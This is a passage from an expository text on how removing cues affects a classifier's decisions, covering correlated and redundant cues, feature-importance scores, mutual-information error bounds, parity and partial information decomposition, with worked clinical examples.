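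This is also the agreement between the full quiz and question 1 alone. In general, the expected agreement is the average same-decision probability, except that the full and shortened versions may have different thresholds. Questions 1 and 3 also gave 91%, so once the instructor has dropped question 2, dropping question 3 as well changes no further decisions.

### Real data and estimated weights

Choi and Van den Broeck tested how often a classifier makes the same decision after losing at least half of its cues. They trained naive Bayes classifiers on medical data and kept the cues that maximised agreement with the full classifier. The reduced classifier gave the same answer as the full one in 98.6% of test cases on a diabetes data set with eight cues, and in 92.5% on a heart disease data set with thirteen.

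They chose a second set of cues for each classifier, this time to maximise accuracy on the training data. On the diabetes test cases, this second set was right 72.6% of the time, compared with 71.2% for the cues chosen for agreement. On the heart disease test cases, the second set did worse, at 79.2% compared with 84.9%. These percentages correspond to about 146 diabetes cases and 53 heart disease cases, so the differences are two and three people, too few to show which approach is better.

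About 21% of the reduced sets of cues for diabetes had a higher average accuracy than all eight cues. For heart disease, only 2% of the reduced sets did better than the full set. An extra cue never increases the error rate of a classifier that knows the true probabilities, but these classifiers estimated their weights from limited data and treated the cues as conditionally independent. Removing a cue can therefore improve their accuracy by eliminating a badly estimated weight or by preventing the same evidence from being counted twice.

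Hughes calculated how the amount of data limits the useful number of cues. He averaged the accuracy over all possible classification problems with two equally common classes. With 100 past cases to learn from, the average peaks at 71.6% when the cues have eight possible combinations of values, as three yes-or-no cues do. With 1,000 cases, it peaks at 73.9% with 23 combinations. Beyond each peak, more combinations lower the accuracy because there are too few cases of each. The limits are so low because Hughes's classifier estimates a separate probability for every combination. Naive Bayes needs only one table per cue and can usually learn from fewer cases.

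### Strong cues and common cues

A cue's effect on accuracy depends on both its likelihood ratio and how often it is present. Suppose 5% of infected patients and 0.05% of healthy ones have a rash. The rash has a likelihood ratio of 100 and a weight of 4.61, but its absence has a weight of only −0.05.

At even prior odds, a doctor who looks only for the rash is right 52.5% of the time. A single test with *p* = 0.7 is right 70% of the time, although its weight is less than a fifth of the rash's. For one yes-or-no cue at even odds, accuracy is one half plus half the difference between the cue's frequencies in the two groups. That difference is 4.95 percentage points for the rash and 40 points for the test.

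The same formula applies to several cues if we replace the difference in frequencies with the total variation distance. To calculate it, we add up the absolute differences between the two groups' probabilities for every combination of cues and halve the sum. The number of combinations doubles with each yes-or-no cue, so Kontorovich (2024), in *Aggregation of expert advice, revisited*, derives upper and lower bounds on the error of the best rule. He knew of no useful earlier bounds for cues that, like the rash, are more reliable for one group than the other.

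Suppose the doctor has the results of five tests with *p* = 0.7 and also looks for the rash. The rash outweighs even five negative tests, whose weights add up to −4.24, so the doctor answers yes for every patient who has it. The absence of the rash never changes the answer, because its weight is smaller than 0.85, the smallest margin the tests can leave. The six cues give the right answer 84.1% of the time. Removing the rash as a cue lowers accuracy by 0.4 percentage points, while removing one of the tests lowers it by 4.8.

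For a patient who has the rash, it can be the most important cue by far. With two positive tests and three negative ones, the probability of infection is 0.98 with the rash and 0.30 if the doctor has not looked for it. But only 1.5% of patients with these test results have the rash, so the probability that a doctor who decides before looking would make the same decision afterwards (the same-decision probability) is 98.5%.

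Rare cues can still matter if there are many of them. Twenty independent signs as rare as the rash would together give 81.6% accuracy at even prior odds, because 64% of infected patients have at least one of them, compared with 1% of healthy patients. Removing one sign would reduce accuracy by 0.9 percentage points. A person who wants to hide something, for example by deleting the most revealing Likes from a Facebook profile, should therefore consider the cues present in that profile rather than those that matter most in the population.

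### The best two cues need not be the two best

Even an accurate ranking of single cues is not always a good guide to which ones to keep. The next example has three yes-or-no cues, again with even prior odds and independence given the class. Using all three gives an error rate of 4.8%.

| Cue | Present if infected | Present if healthy | Error with this cue alone | Error with the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
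| A | 90% | 10% | 10.0% | 5.9% |
| B | 80% | 5% | 12.5% | 6.9% |
| C | 71% | 1% | 15.0% | 8.3% |

Cue A is the most accurate cue on its own, but removing it increases the doctor's error the least, by 1.1 percentage points. Removing C, the least accurate on its own, increases the error by 3.4 points. The most accurate pair consists of the two cues that are least accurate individually.

With any two of these cues, the best rule is to answer yes if at least one is present. The doctor then misses an infection only if both cues are absent, so the miss rates multiply, while the combined false alarm rate is nearly the sum of the two separate rates. A and B miss only 2% of infections but raise a false alarm for 14.5% of healthy patients, while B and C miss 5.8% and raise a false alarm for 6%. C misses many infections on its own, but another cue can catch most of those, and C adds very few false alarms.

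*The Best Two Independent Measurements Are Not the Two Best* (Cover, 1974) traces the discovery to an example by Elashoff, in which the best single measurement forms a better pair with the third best than with the second best. Toussaint (1971), in *Note on optimal selection of independent binary-valued features for pattern recognition*, then showed that the best set may leave out the best single cue. Kuncheva, Hoare and Cockcraft call this perhaps the most curious result in the 1970s literature on independent yes-or-no cues. Toussaint's three measurements rank in the same order as those in the table, both singly and in pairs.

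Cover considered repeated measurements. In his example, the first of two experiments is better if the observer can make only one observation. With two observations, running the second experiment twice is best, running each once is next, and running the first twice is worst. Cues A and C behave the same way. Two independent observations of C give an error of 5.2%, one of each cue gives 6.9%, and two of A give 10%. A is equally reliable for both groups, so a second observation of it adds no accuracy, just like the clinic's second test.

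The ranking does work for graded cues that are independent and normally distributed with equal spreads. Their squared separations add up, so the two cues with the largest separations are always the best pair. Correlation removes this guarantee. Cover and others proved that with correlated, normally distributed measurements, the possible sets of cues can rank in any order of error, provided that no set has a higher error than a smaller set it contains. A cue that is useless alone can also become valuable when combined with a correlated cue.

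So no method that adds or removes one cue at a time, without considering every possible set, is sure to find the best set of a given size. The number of sets grows quickly, and there are already 27,132 ways to choose six cues from 19. Choi and Van den Broeck reduce the work by calculating the highest agreement that any subset of a group of cues could reach. If this is no higher than the best agreement found so far, the search can safely skip them all. On a hepatitis data set with 19 cues, their program evaluated only 2,208 sets to find the best one with at most six cues, but still took more than an hour.

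## Correlated cues

So far, the clinic's cues have been independent given whether the patient is infected, but real cues often have correlated errors. The doctor might measure several blood proteins, each higher on average in infected patients. Dehydration can raise them all at once, so an uninfected patient with one high reading will probably have others. The figures here are again worked examples, with normally distributed readings and, unless stated otherwise, even prior odds. After a cue is removed, the doctor uses the best rule for the remaining readings.

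### Shared noise and its ceiling

Let each of *n* readings have a separation of *d*, and let every pair have the same positive correlation ρ within each class. Each reading then behaves like the sum of three parts: the average for the patient's class, a disturbance with variance ρ that all the patient's readings share, and a disturbance of its own with variance 1 − ρ. The readings are interchangeable, so the best rule weights them equally and looks at their average. Averaging shrinks the separate disturbances but leaves the shared one at full size:

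variance of the average = ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*

The two classes' averages are still *d* apart. Dividing *d*² by this variance gives the squared separation of all *n* readings together:

*D*² = *n* × *d*²/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

If ρ is zero, this is *n* × *d*², the sum for independent cues. If ρ is positive, *D*² cannot exceed *d*²/ρ, however many readings the doctor takes, because averaging does not remove the disturbance the readings share.

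This formula uses the correlation within each class, which is lower than the correlation across all patients. If half the patients are infected and each reading has a separation of 1, a correlation of 0.3 within each class corresponds to 0.44 across all patients.

Dividing *D*² by *d*² gives the *effective number* of cues, the number of independent cues of the same strength that would be equally informative:

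effective number = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

The idea comes from research on combining expert opinions. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) found that a set of sources whose estimates have correlated errors is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper bounds on precision "tend to be remarkably low". Their formula for the equivalent number of equally correlated experts, restated in Broomell and Budescu's *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, is the same as the formula for the effective number above.

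The table compares readings with *d* = 1 and ρ = 0.3 with independent readings of the same strength. Losses are in percentage points.

| Readings before removal | Effective number if correlated | Accuracy if correlated | Loss if one goes | Accuracy if independent | Loss if one goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.54 | 73.2% | 4.1 | 76.0% | 6.9 |
| 5 | 2.27 | 77.5% | 0.9 | 86.8% | 2.7 |
| 10 | 2.70 | 79.4% | 0.2 | 94.3% | 1.0 |
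| 20 | 2.99 | 80.6% | 0.07 | 98.7% | 0.2 |
| No limit | 3.33 | 81.9% | 0 | 100% | 0 |

Removing one of five readings lowers accuracy by 0.9 percentage points if the readings are correlated and by 2.7 if they are independent. Correlation also lowers the accuracy of the whole set, by much more than it reduces the loss from a single removal. A doctor with four independent readings is right 84.1% of the time, more often than a doctor with any number of these correlated readings.

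Removing an independent reading always multiplies the error by at least 1.13, but removing a correlated reading multiplies it by only 1.04 when there are five and 1.01 when there are ten. This factor approaches 1 as the number of readings grows, because the error levels off at 18.1%. The argument that one more cue can still prevent a sizeable share of the remaining errors therefore fails for a large set of cues with shared noise.

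### How correlated are real sources?

Broomell and Budescu collect measured correlations between experts' judgments. In one study, 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast how many pages it would sell in a year, all from the same five pieces of information. The average correlation between two forecasters was 0.60. Other studies found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. Experts often have similar training and look at the same data. In Broomell and Budescu's model, the correlation between the cues is the central influence on how closely experts agree.

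These correlations are between opinions, which can agree because they are all right, so they can't be used as the correlation within each class. The same expression has a second use, which Broomell and Budescu take from the psychologist Robin Hogarth. When applied to correlations between opinions, it gives the factor by which averaging raises the squared correlation between forecast and truth. For the 13 forecasters at *Time*, this factor is about 1.6, and adding an unlimited number of equally good forecasters would raise it only to 1.67. At the correlations found in medicine, the limit is about 1.3.

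Hogarth also showed that a new expert is more valuable if they lower the group's average correlation, and that simply adding the most accurate individuals is a worse strategy. Suppose the doctor in the clinic has the five correlated readings and a sixth that is equally strong on its own but independent of the others within each class. The six together are 81.7% accurate. Removing the independent reading lowers accuracy by 4.3 points, about seven times the 0.6 points lost by removing one of the other five.

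### Cues that cancel noise

Correlation can also make a cue more valuable. Suppose a doctor measures a protein with a separation of 1 and also measures dehydration. Dehydration is equally common among infected and healthy patients, so it has no separation and is useless on its own. But within each class, its correlation with the protein reading is 0.8. If a badly dehydrated patient has a high protein level, dehydration probably explains much of the rise.

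The best rule subtracts 0.8 times the dehydration reading from the protein reading. This leaves the class averages 1 apart, because dehydration has the same average in both classes, but it removes 64% of the variance, reducing the standard deviation from 1 to 0.6. The separation rises to 1/0.6 = 1.67 standard deviations, and accuracy rises from 69.1% to 79.8%. Removing a cue that contains no information about infection by itself therefore lowers accuracy by 10.6 percentage points, more than removing any of the correlated readings in the previous table. Psychologists call such a cue a suppressor.

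For two cues with separations *d*₁ and *d*₂, the general formula is

*D*² = (*d*₁² + *d*₂² − 2ρ*d*₁*d*₂)/(1 − ρ²)

The next table keeps the first cue's separation at 1 and the correlation at 0.8, and varies the strength of the second cue.

| Separation of second cue | Its accuracy alone | Accuracy of both cues | Loss if the second cue goes (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 69.1% | 70.1% | 0.9 |
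| 0.8 | 65.5% | 69.1% | 0 |
| 0.4 | 57.9% | 72.6% | 3.5 |
| 0 | 50.0% | 79.8% | 10.6 |

A second cue with a separation of 0.8 adds no accuracy here, although it is right almost two thirds of the time on its own. Its correlation with the first cue fully accounts for its separation, so once the doctor knows the first reading, the second provides no further information. If the second cue had a smaller separation at the same correlation, the best rule would give it a negative weight and use it to correct the first cue.

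Negative correlation between two useful cues helps in a similar way, because their errors tend to cancel when the doctor adds them. Two cues that each have a separation of 1 give an accuracy of 80.1% together if their correlation is −0.3, compared with 76.0% if they are independent. Removing one of them lowers accuracy by 11.0 percentage points instead of 6.9.

These gains depend on knowing the correlation accurately. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, explain geometrically why another correlated expert usually adds very little, but also show that Clemen and Winkler's formula gives "bizarre results" when the errors become almost perfectly dependent. The formula for two cues can also give strange results. With separations of 1 and 0.9 and a correlation of 0.99, it gives an accuracy of 72.3%. Raising the correlation to 0.999 increases the accuracy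 to 88.8%, because the two readings then have almost identical noise and the small difference between them reveals the class. Few doctors would have enough past cases to tell these two correlations apart with confidence.

In *Combining Economic Forecasts*, Clemen and Winkler (1986) combined forecasts of growth in US gross national product from four econometric models, for two measures of growth and four time horizons. Weighting the forecasts by the variances and correlations of the models' errors, estimated from the previous 20 quarters, did worse than a simple average in seven of the eight comparisons. Ignoring the correlations and weighting each forecast by its precision alone did about as well as the simple average. For nominal growth over four quarters, the mean squared error was 76.5 with the estimated correlations, 50.9 without them and 47.9 for the simple average. When the correlations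 are high, small errors in estimating them change the weights drastically and can even make some negative.

### Counting the same evidence twice

The dehydration reading has the same distribution in both classes, so naive Bayes gives it a weight of zero and is right 69.1% of the time with or without it. When cues are redundant, naive Bayes makes the opposite mistake and counts the same evidence more than once.

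Suppose the visitor from the dog example sees muddy boots in the porch, sees them again in a photograph of the porch, and then hears about them from a neighbour who has looked in. If the photograph and the neighbour are perfectly reliable, these are three copies of one cue with a likelihood ratio of 3, but naive Bayes multiplies the ratio three times, giving 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. At even prior odds, the correct probability of a dog is 0.75 and naive Bayes gives 0.964. At the original base rate of one in ten, the correct probability is 0.25 and naive Bayes gives 0.75, so the answer changes from no to yes.

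Removing the copies also loses no information, although the naive Bayes estimates make it look as if it does. At the base rate of one in ten, the estimated probability falls from 0.75 to 0.50 when the photograph is removed, and to 0.25 when the neighbour's report is removed as well.

Double counting can also make cues outside the repeated group seem less important than they are. Suppose the visitor also finds a dog bowl, with a likelihood ratio of 4, independent of the boots within each class. The correct odds are (1/9) × 3 × 4 = 4/3, a probability of 0.57. Without the bowl they fall to 1/3, a probability of 0.25, so removing it changes the answer. Naive Bayes gives inflated odds of 12 to 1 with the bowl and 3 to 1 without it, so its answer stays the same and the bowl appears not to matter.

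Partial overlap has a similar but milder effect. For *n* equally correlated readings, naive Bayes multiplies the weight of the evidence by 1 + (*n* − 1)ρ, the same factor by which *n* is divided to get the effective number of readings. With five readings and a correlation of 0.3, this factor is 2.2, and naive Bayes gives a patient whose true probability of infection is 0.75 a probability of 0.92.

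At even prior odds, the inflated probabilities cause no additional errors. Multiplying the log-odds by 2.2 cannot change their sign, so naive Bayes classifies every patient the same way as the best rule, and both are right 77.5% of the time. With unequal prior odds, decisions change because naive Bayes inflates the evidence but not the base rate. The next table assumes that 10% of patients are infected.

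| Readings | Error of the best rule | Error of naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.8% | 11.7% |
| 4 | 9.0% | 11.0% |
| 2 | 9.5% | 9.8% |
| None | 10.0% | 10.0% |

With all five readings, naive Bayes makes more errors than a doctor who ignores the readings and calls every patient healthy. Removing readings lowers its error until two are left, because there is less evidence to count twice. The best rule gets slightly worse with each removal. Cues often overlap like this in large sets such as Facebook Likes, where the same people tend to like related pages.

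### Why naive Bayes can still classify well

Naive Bayes has a good record even on data that clearly violate its independence assumption. Pedro Domingos and Michael Pazzani gave the standard explanation in the 1990s, which is that a classifier only needs to rank the right class first and can do so even when its probabilities are badly wrong. The five readings at even prior odds are an example. Building on this explanation, Kuncheva and Hoare note in *Error-Dependency Relationships for the Naïve Bayes Classifier with Binary Features* that naive Bayes is optimal both when the cues are completely independent and when they are completely dependent, since copies of one cue all favor the same class. The second case requires equally common classes, as the three reports of muddy boots show. More dependence therefore does not always mean more errors.

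Kuncheva and Hoare then examine how much extra error naive Bayes can make with two yes-or-no cues and two equally common classes. They assume that the cues are independent in one class and dependent in the other. They prove that naive Bayes can choose the wrong class for at most three of the four possible combinations of cues, so its error rate exceeds that of the best rule by at most 1.5 times the covariance of the cues in the dependent class. In 10,000 randomly generated problems, the extra error was well below this limit in most cases, and in some it was zero even with very strong dependence.

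They also compared dependence with accuracy on 23 real data sets. The average dependence between pairs of cues had almost no correlation with the accuracy of naive Bayes (0.06). In the two data sets with the highest average dependence, naive Bayes classified 98% of zoo animals correctly but only 62% of crabs. A measure of how much the dependence differs between the classes had a correlation of 0.72 with accuracy, with larger differences going with higher accuracy. However, these comparisons use the accuracy itself rather than the shortfall from the best possible rule, so they partly reflect how easy each data set is.

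These results apply only to the yes-or-no answer. The probabilities can still be wrong, and a removal analysis based on naive Bayes uses them to calculate margins. A classifier can therefore have a low error rate and still be a poor guide to which cues a decision depends on.

### Importance scores that miss a whole group

A common way to measure a cue's importance is to remove it, refit the model and record how much the error rises. Statisticians call this score LOCO, for "leave out covariates". It correctly measures the loss from one removal, but it can be misleading as a measure of how much information the cue contains.

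Suppose the doctor has five readings, each with a separation of 1.5 and a correlation of 0.9 with the others. A sixth reading has a separation of only 0.5 and is independent of the rest within each class. Using all six, the doctor is right 79.4% of the time.

| Removed | Loss of accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| One of the five near-copies | 0.06 |
| The weak independent reading | 1.1 |
| Four of the five near-copies | 0.9 |
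| All five near-copies | 19.5 |

Removing the weak reading lowers accuracy about 20 times as much as removing any one of the near-copies, although each near-copy is far more accurate on its own. The near-copies have tiny drop-one scores because removing one leaves four substitutes in place. The six scores add up to 1.4 points, while the six readings together improve on guessing by 29.4 points.

Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023) call this "correlation distortion" in *Feature Importance*. They study models that predict a number, and measure the loss as an increase in the mean squared error. In a linear model, the drop-one score of a cue is the product of two factors:

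score = (coefficient of the cue)² × (variance of the cue that the other cues cannot predict)

The first factor describes how strongly the prediction depends on the cue, and the second describes how hard the cue is to replace. If a cue has a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8 with the only other cue, the second factor is 0.36. At a correlation of 0.99 it is 0.02, and for an exact copy it is zero, however large the coefficient. Verdinelli and Wasserman accept that zero is the correct measure of the accuracy lost by removing one cue, but they worry that a user may conclude that the outcome is unrelated to that cue.

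*Shapley values*, an alternative from game theory, average a cue's contribution over all possible subsets of the other cues. Some researchers have recommended them as a remedy because they give identical cues an equal, positive share of the credit. Verdinelli and Wasserman argue that this replaces one distortion with another. If *d* cues are exact copies and only the first appears in the equation for the outcome, each gets 1/*d* of the credit, including those that play no part in the equation. An important cue with many copies can therefore get a score close to zero.

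Later simulations in *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) found the same problem. All the methods tested on a linear model identified the important cue when its correlation with another cue was 0.2, but at 0.8 its drop-one score shrank. *Shapley Marginal Surplus for Strong Models* (2024) also notes that drop-one scores measure each variable's marginal contribution but not how useful the variables are as a group.

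The distortion depends on whether the model is refitted. Another common score shuffles one cue's values among the cases and leaves the model unchanged. *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures* (2025) explains that shuffling raises the error more when the cue's coefficient is larger, even if other cues contain the same information, because the model can't shift weight to them. In the clinic, shuffling one near-copy without refitting lowers accuracy by 1.1 points, which is the loss for a doctor who unknowingly relies on a mixed-up laboratory result. Removing it and refitting lowers accuracy by only 0.06 points, which is the loss for a doctor who knows that the result is missing.

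Verdinelli and Wasserman had earlier proposed a correction in *Decorrelated Variable Importance* (2021). It estimates what the drop-one score would have been if the cue had been independent of the others. In a linear model with standardised cues, this is the squared coefficient. If two cues nearly always rise and fall together, the data contain few cases in which one is high and the other low, so the method has to extrapolate and the confidence intervals become wide. In their later paper, Verdinelli and Wasserman call the correction "a Faustian bargain" and recommend a slightly modified drop-one score instead. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) questions whether importance scores should always be free of correlation, since that depends on what the user wants them to capture.

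For someone deciding what to remove, the score should reflect correlation, because a cue with good substitutes can be removed with little loss of accuracy. But scores for single removals shouldn't be used to judge the removal of several cues at once. Verdinelli and Wasserman also define the drop-one score for a set of cues, which is the loss after removing the whole set and refitting. In the clinic, this score is 19.5 points for the five near-copies. A doctor who dropped every reading with a score below 0.1 would discard all five and be left with an accuracy of 59.9%. Recalculating the scores after each removal would avoid this, because the last near-copy's score rises to 18.7 points once the other four are gone. Similarly, a patient who wants to hide an infection would achieve almost nothing by withholding only four of the five readings.

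## Information that only one cue carries

The dehydration reading was useless alone but valuable when combined with the protein reading. Each near-copy was easy to replace, even though it was accurate alone. In both cases, the accuracy lost by removing a cue depended on how much information it added for a doctor who already had the others. Information theory measures this added information for cues of any kind, without assuming normal distributions or equal strengths.

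### Entropy and mutual information

*Entropy* measures how uncertain an answer is. If the possible answers have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the entropy is

H(Y) = −(*p*₁ log *p*₁ + *p*₂ log *p*₂ + …)

Logarithms to base 2 give the entropy in bits, and natural logarithms give it in nats, the modern name for Turing's natural bans. One bit is 0.693 nats. A yes-or-no answer has an entropy of 1 bit at even odds, 0.469 bits if one answer has a probability of 0.9, and zero if the answer is certain.

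Suppose half of the clinic's patients are infected and the doctor has two tests, each right 90% of the time and independent given infection status. Before any test, the entropy of infection status is 1 bit. After one result, the likelier answer has probability 0.9 and the entropy is 0.469 bits. The reduction of 0.531 bits is the *mutual information* between infection status Y and the first test's result X₁, written I(Y; X₁).

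The two tests agree for 82% of patients. The likelier answer then has a probability of 0.988, and only 0.095 bits remain. For the other 18% the results cancel and the full bit remains. The average is 0.258 bits, so the two tests together provide 0.742 bits. The second test's addition is its *conditional mutual information*:

I(Y; X₂ | X₁) = H(Y | X₁) − H(Y | X₁, X₂) = 0.469 − 0.258 = 0.211 bits

Each test provides 0.531 bits alone but only 0.211 bits to a doctor who already has the other's result. By the chain rule, these add up to the total information from both tests, 0.531 + 0.211 = 0.742 bits.

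### The price of a removal

If we grade the doctor's probabilities by the *log score*, instead of grading yes-or-no answers, conditional mutual information is the amount by which the average penalty rises when a test is removed. The log score penalises a forecast by minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true answer. The penalty for a forecast of 0.9 is 0.152 bits if it is right and 3.322 bits if it is wrong. With one test, the average penalty is therefore 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.469 bits, which is the remaining entropy. With both tests it is 0.258 bits, so removing one adds 0.211 bits.

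The same holds for any set of cues. A doctor who gives the correct probabilities pays an average penalty equal to the remaining entropy, and so

increase in average penalty = H(Y | the rest) − H(Y | all cues) = I(Y; X | the rest)

This is the drop-one score from the previous section, calculated with the log score instead of the error rate. It assumes the doctor uses the remaining cues optimally.

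Removing a cue can lose information without reducing accuracy. At even prior odds, removing one of two equally accurate tests lowers the doctor's log score by 0.211 bits but leaves accuracy unchanged. An optimal doctor can't lose accuracy without losing information, because if the conditional mutual information is zero, the probabilities are the same with and without the cue.

### From information to errors

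Beraha, Metelli and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Selection via Mutual Information*, prove a limit on the accuracy that a given amount of information can cost. Let ν be the conditional mutual information of the removed cue in nats. If the doctor uses the best rule both before and after the removal, then

error after removal ≤ error before removal + √(2ν)

The proof starts with a single patient. Let P be the probabilities of the possible answers given all the cues, and Q the probabilities without the removed cue. The doctor's best answer is *a* under P and *b* under Q. Switching from *a* to *b* raises the chance of an error by P(*a*) − P(*b*), which we can split in two:

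P(*a*) − P(*b*) = [P(*a*) − Q(*b*)] + [Q(*b*) − P(*b*)]

The first bracket is the difference between the highest probability in P and the highest in Q. The second is the difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same answer. Neither can exceed the total variation distance between P and Q (half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities), so the extra chance of an error is at most twice that distance.

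*Pinsker's inequality* limits the total variation distance to at most √(*K*/2), where *K* is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, the extra log-score penalty for forecasting with Q when P is correct. The extra chance of an error for this patient is therefore at most √(2*K*). The average of *K* over all patients is ν, and an average of square roots never exceeds the square root of the average, so the average extra chance of an error is at most √(2ν).

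We can halve this bound. Among patients who look the same without the removed cue, Q(*b*) is by definition the average of P(*b*), so the second bracket averages to zero. Only the first bracket remains, so the error rises by at most √(ν/2).

### Models of limited capacity

Both bounds apply to an ideal rule that uses all the information in the remaining cues. Beraha and colleagues warn that a model of limited capacity can lose more accuracy. In their example, a model predicts a number from two cues, *z* and *e*^*z*, and the right answer is a weighted sum of the two. Either cue determines the other exactly, so removing one loses no information. A linear model still needs both, because it cannot calculate a logarithm or an exponential.

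The same can happen with a yes-or-no answer. Suppose an infection always makes a patient's temperature abnormal, too high in half of the cases and too low in the other half. The chart lists both the temperature and its distance from normal. The distance can be calculated from the temperature, so its conditional mutual information is zero and an ideal rule loses no accuracy without it. But a model that can only apply one cutoff to each number is right 100% of the time with the distance and 75% without it, because a single cutoff on the temperature misses either the feverish patients or the cold ones.

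### Diminishing returns

The two 90% tests are independent given the infection status, yet most of what one provides is also available from the other. To see why, we can use the chain rule to write the information that a cue X gives about the answer and the other cues together in two ways:

I(X; Y) + I(X; the rest | Y) = I(X; the rest) + I(X; Y | the rest)

If the cues are independent given the class, the second term on the left is zero. Mutual information is symmetric, so rearranging gives

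I(Y; X | the rest) = I(Y; X) − I(X; the rest)

The information that only X carries is the information X provides about the answer minus the information the other cues provide about X. The two tests agree for 82% of patients because both respond to the infection, so their mutual information is 0.320 bits. A test provides 0.531 bits about the infection, so 0.531 − 0.320 = 0.211 bits are unique to it. As the doctor adds more tests, the other tests predict the removed test's result almost as well as the infection status would, and the information unique to that test approaches zero.

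The chain rule also limits how large the unique parts can be. Adding *n* such cues one at a time provides at most H(Y) in total, because cues cannot remove more uncertainty than there is. Each cue adds at least as much to the earlier cues as it would to all the others, since a larger set overlaps with it at least as much. The amounts of information lost by removing each cue on its own therefore sum to at most H(Y). If the cues are interchangeable, removing one loses at most H(Y)/*n*. If they differ in strength, this limit applies to the average loss. With two equally common classes, H(Y) is one bit, so fewer than ten cues can each carry more than a tenth of a bit that the others lack.

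The next table applies these limits to the clinic's weaker tests, which are right 70% of the time. The last two columns give accuracy losses as fractions.

| Tests before removal | H(Y)/*n* (nats) | Exact ν (nats) | Largest possible loss, √(ν/2) | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.693 | 0.082 | 0.203 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.347 | 0.069 | 0.186 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.231 | 0.060 | 0.173 | 0.084 |
| 5 | 0.139 | 0.046 | 0.151 | 0.053 |
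| 21 | 0.033 | 0.0076 | 0.062 | 0.006 |

The halved bound is almost exact for a single test but far too loose for many. If all we know about 21 tests is that they are interchangeable and independent given the class, the original theorem bounds the loss at √(2 × 0.033) = 0.257, about 40 times the true figure. Using the exact ν lowers this to 0.123, and the halved bound lowers it to 0.062. The rest of the gap exists because removing a test shifts every patient's probability of infection but can change the answer only when the remaining tests tie. The guarantee based on H(Y)/*n* shrinks only as 1/√*n*, while the actual loss shrinks exponentially.

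This gap matters for a cue-selection method that Beraha and colleagues base on their theorem. The method removes the cue with the smallest conditional mutual information, recalculates the others, and repeats until the removed information adds up to δ²/2, where δ is the largest acceptable rise in the error rate. By the chain rule, this total equals the conditional mutual information of the whole removed set, so the method would not discard all of the near-copies from the previous section. But if δ is one percentage point, the total can be at most 0.00005 nats. One of 21 tests carries about 150 times as much, so the method would keep it, even though removing it would raise the error rate by only 0.6 points.

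### Parity

The limit of H(Y)/*n* depends on the cues being independent given the class. Without this condition, every cue in a set can be indispensable. An example is the *parity* of three independent bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, where the answer is yes if an odd number of them are 1.

In one example, the cues are three independent bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the answer is yes when an odd number of them are 1. Knowing only one or two of the bits doesn't help predict the answer, because the rest are equally likely to make it yes or no. All three together determine it. Removing any one of them therefore lowers accuracy from 100% to 50%, and the same is true of 100 bits.

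Each of the three bits has a conditional mutual information of 1 bit, so the information losses from removing each one add up to 3 bits, although the answer has only 1 bit of entropy. The bits are independent overall but dependent given the class, because the parity and any two bits determine the third. The halved error bound is 0.589, not much above the actual accuracy loss of 0.5.

Any method that examines cues one at a time fails on parity. Naive Bayes gives every bit a weight of zero, so it is right half of the time both before and after a removal. Beraha and colleagues' method for building a set of cues from nothing would start by comparing single bits and score them all zero. Their method for removing cues from the full set would find at its first step that removing any one bit loses a full bit of information.

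Accuracy depends this heavily on every cue only when the observations are almost perfect. Suppose the observer has 100 bits and misreads each with a probability of 1%. An odd number of misreadings reverses the parity, so the observer is right only 57% of the time. Removing a bit then lowers accuracy by 7 percentage points instead of 50.

### A cue that explains the others

A cue can also be essential because it shows how to read the others. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an encrypted letter and a second letter that explains how to decrypt it. A reader needs both to learn the message.

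The clinic's laboratory might print the results of five tests, each right 70% of the time, as plus or minus signs. A plus means "infected" on half of the forms and "healthy" on the other half, and a code in the corner shows which meaning applies. The code alone gives no information about whether the patient is infected, but the test results are also uninformative without it.

| Removed | Information lost (bits) | Accuracy after removal |
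|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 83.7% |
| One test | 0.07 | 78.4% |
| The code | 0.45 | 50.0% |

The code's conditional mutual information equals all the information that the five tests provide together. The code's value depends on how uncertain a doctor is about what the signs mean. If a plus means "infected" on 90% of the forms, a doctor without the code can assume this meaning and still be right 77.0% of the time, so removing the code lowers accuracy by only 6.7 percentage points.

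### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

The code and the repeated muddy boots are opposite extremes, and many pairs of cues lie somewhere in between. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed splitting the information that two cues provide into four parts. *Redundant* information is available from either cue, *unique* information is available from only one of them (which gives two parts, one per cue), and *synergistic* information appears only when someone has both. This approach is called *partial information decomposition*. The parts must satisfy three equations:

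I(Y; X₁) = redundant + unique to X₁

I(Y; X₂) = redundant + unique to X₂

I(Y; X₁, X₂) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic

Subtracting the second equation from the third gives the cost of removing X₁:

I(Y; X₁ | X₂) = unique to X₁ + synergistic

When X₁ is removed, the redundant information remains because X₂ also contains it. The information unique to X₁ is lost, as is the synergistic information, which requires both cues. A person therefore has to withhold both cues to hide the redundant information, but can hide all of the synergistic information by withholding either one.

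*Redundancy and synergy in dual decompositions of mutual information* (2016) explains that earlier researchers usually measured redundancy and synergy together. They used *interaction information*, which is the conditional mutual information of a cue minus its ordinary mutual information. For two cues, this equals synergy minus redundancy, so a pair with half a bit of each scores zero, the same as a pair with neither. Williams and Beer show that with three cues, a purely redundant set can score the same as a purely synergistic one. Three exact copies of the answer and three bits whose parity is the answer both have an interaction information of +1 bit.

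### How much is redundant?

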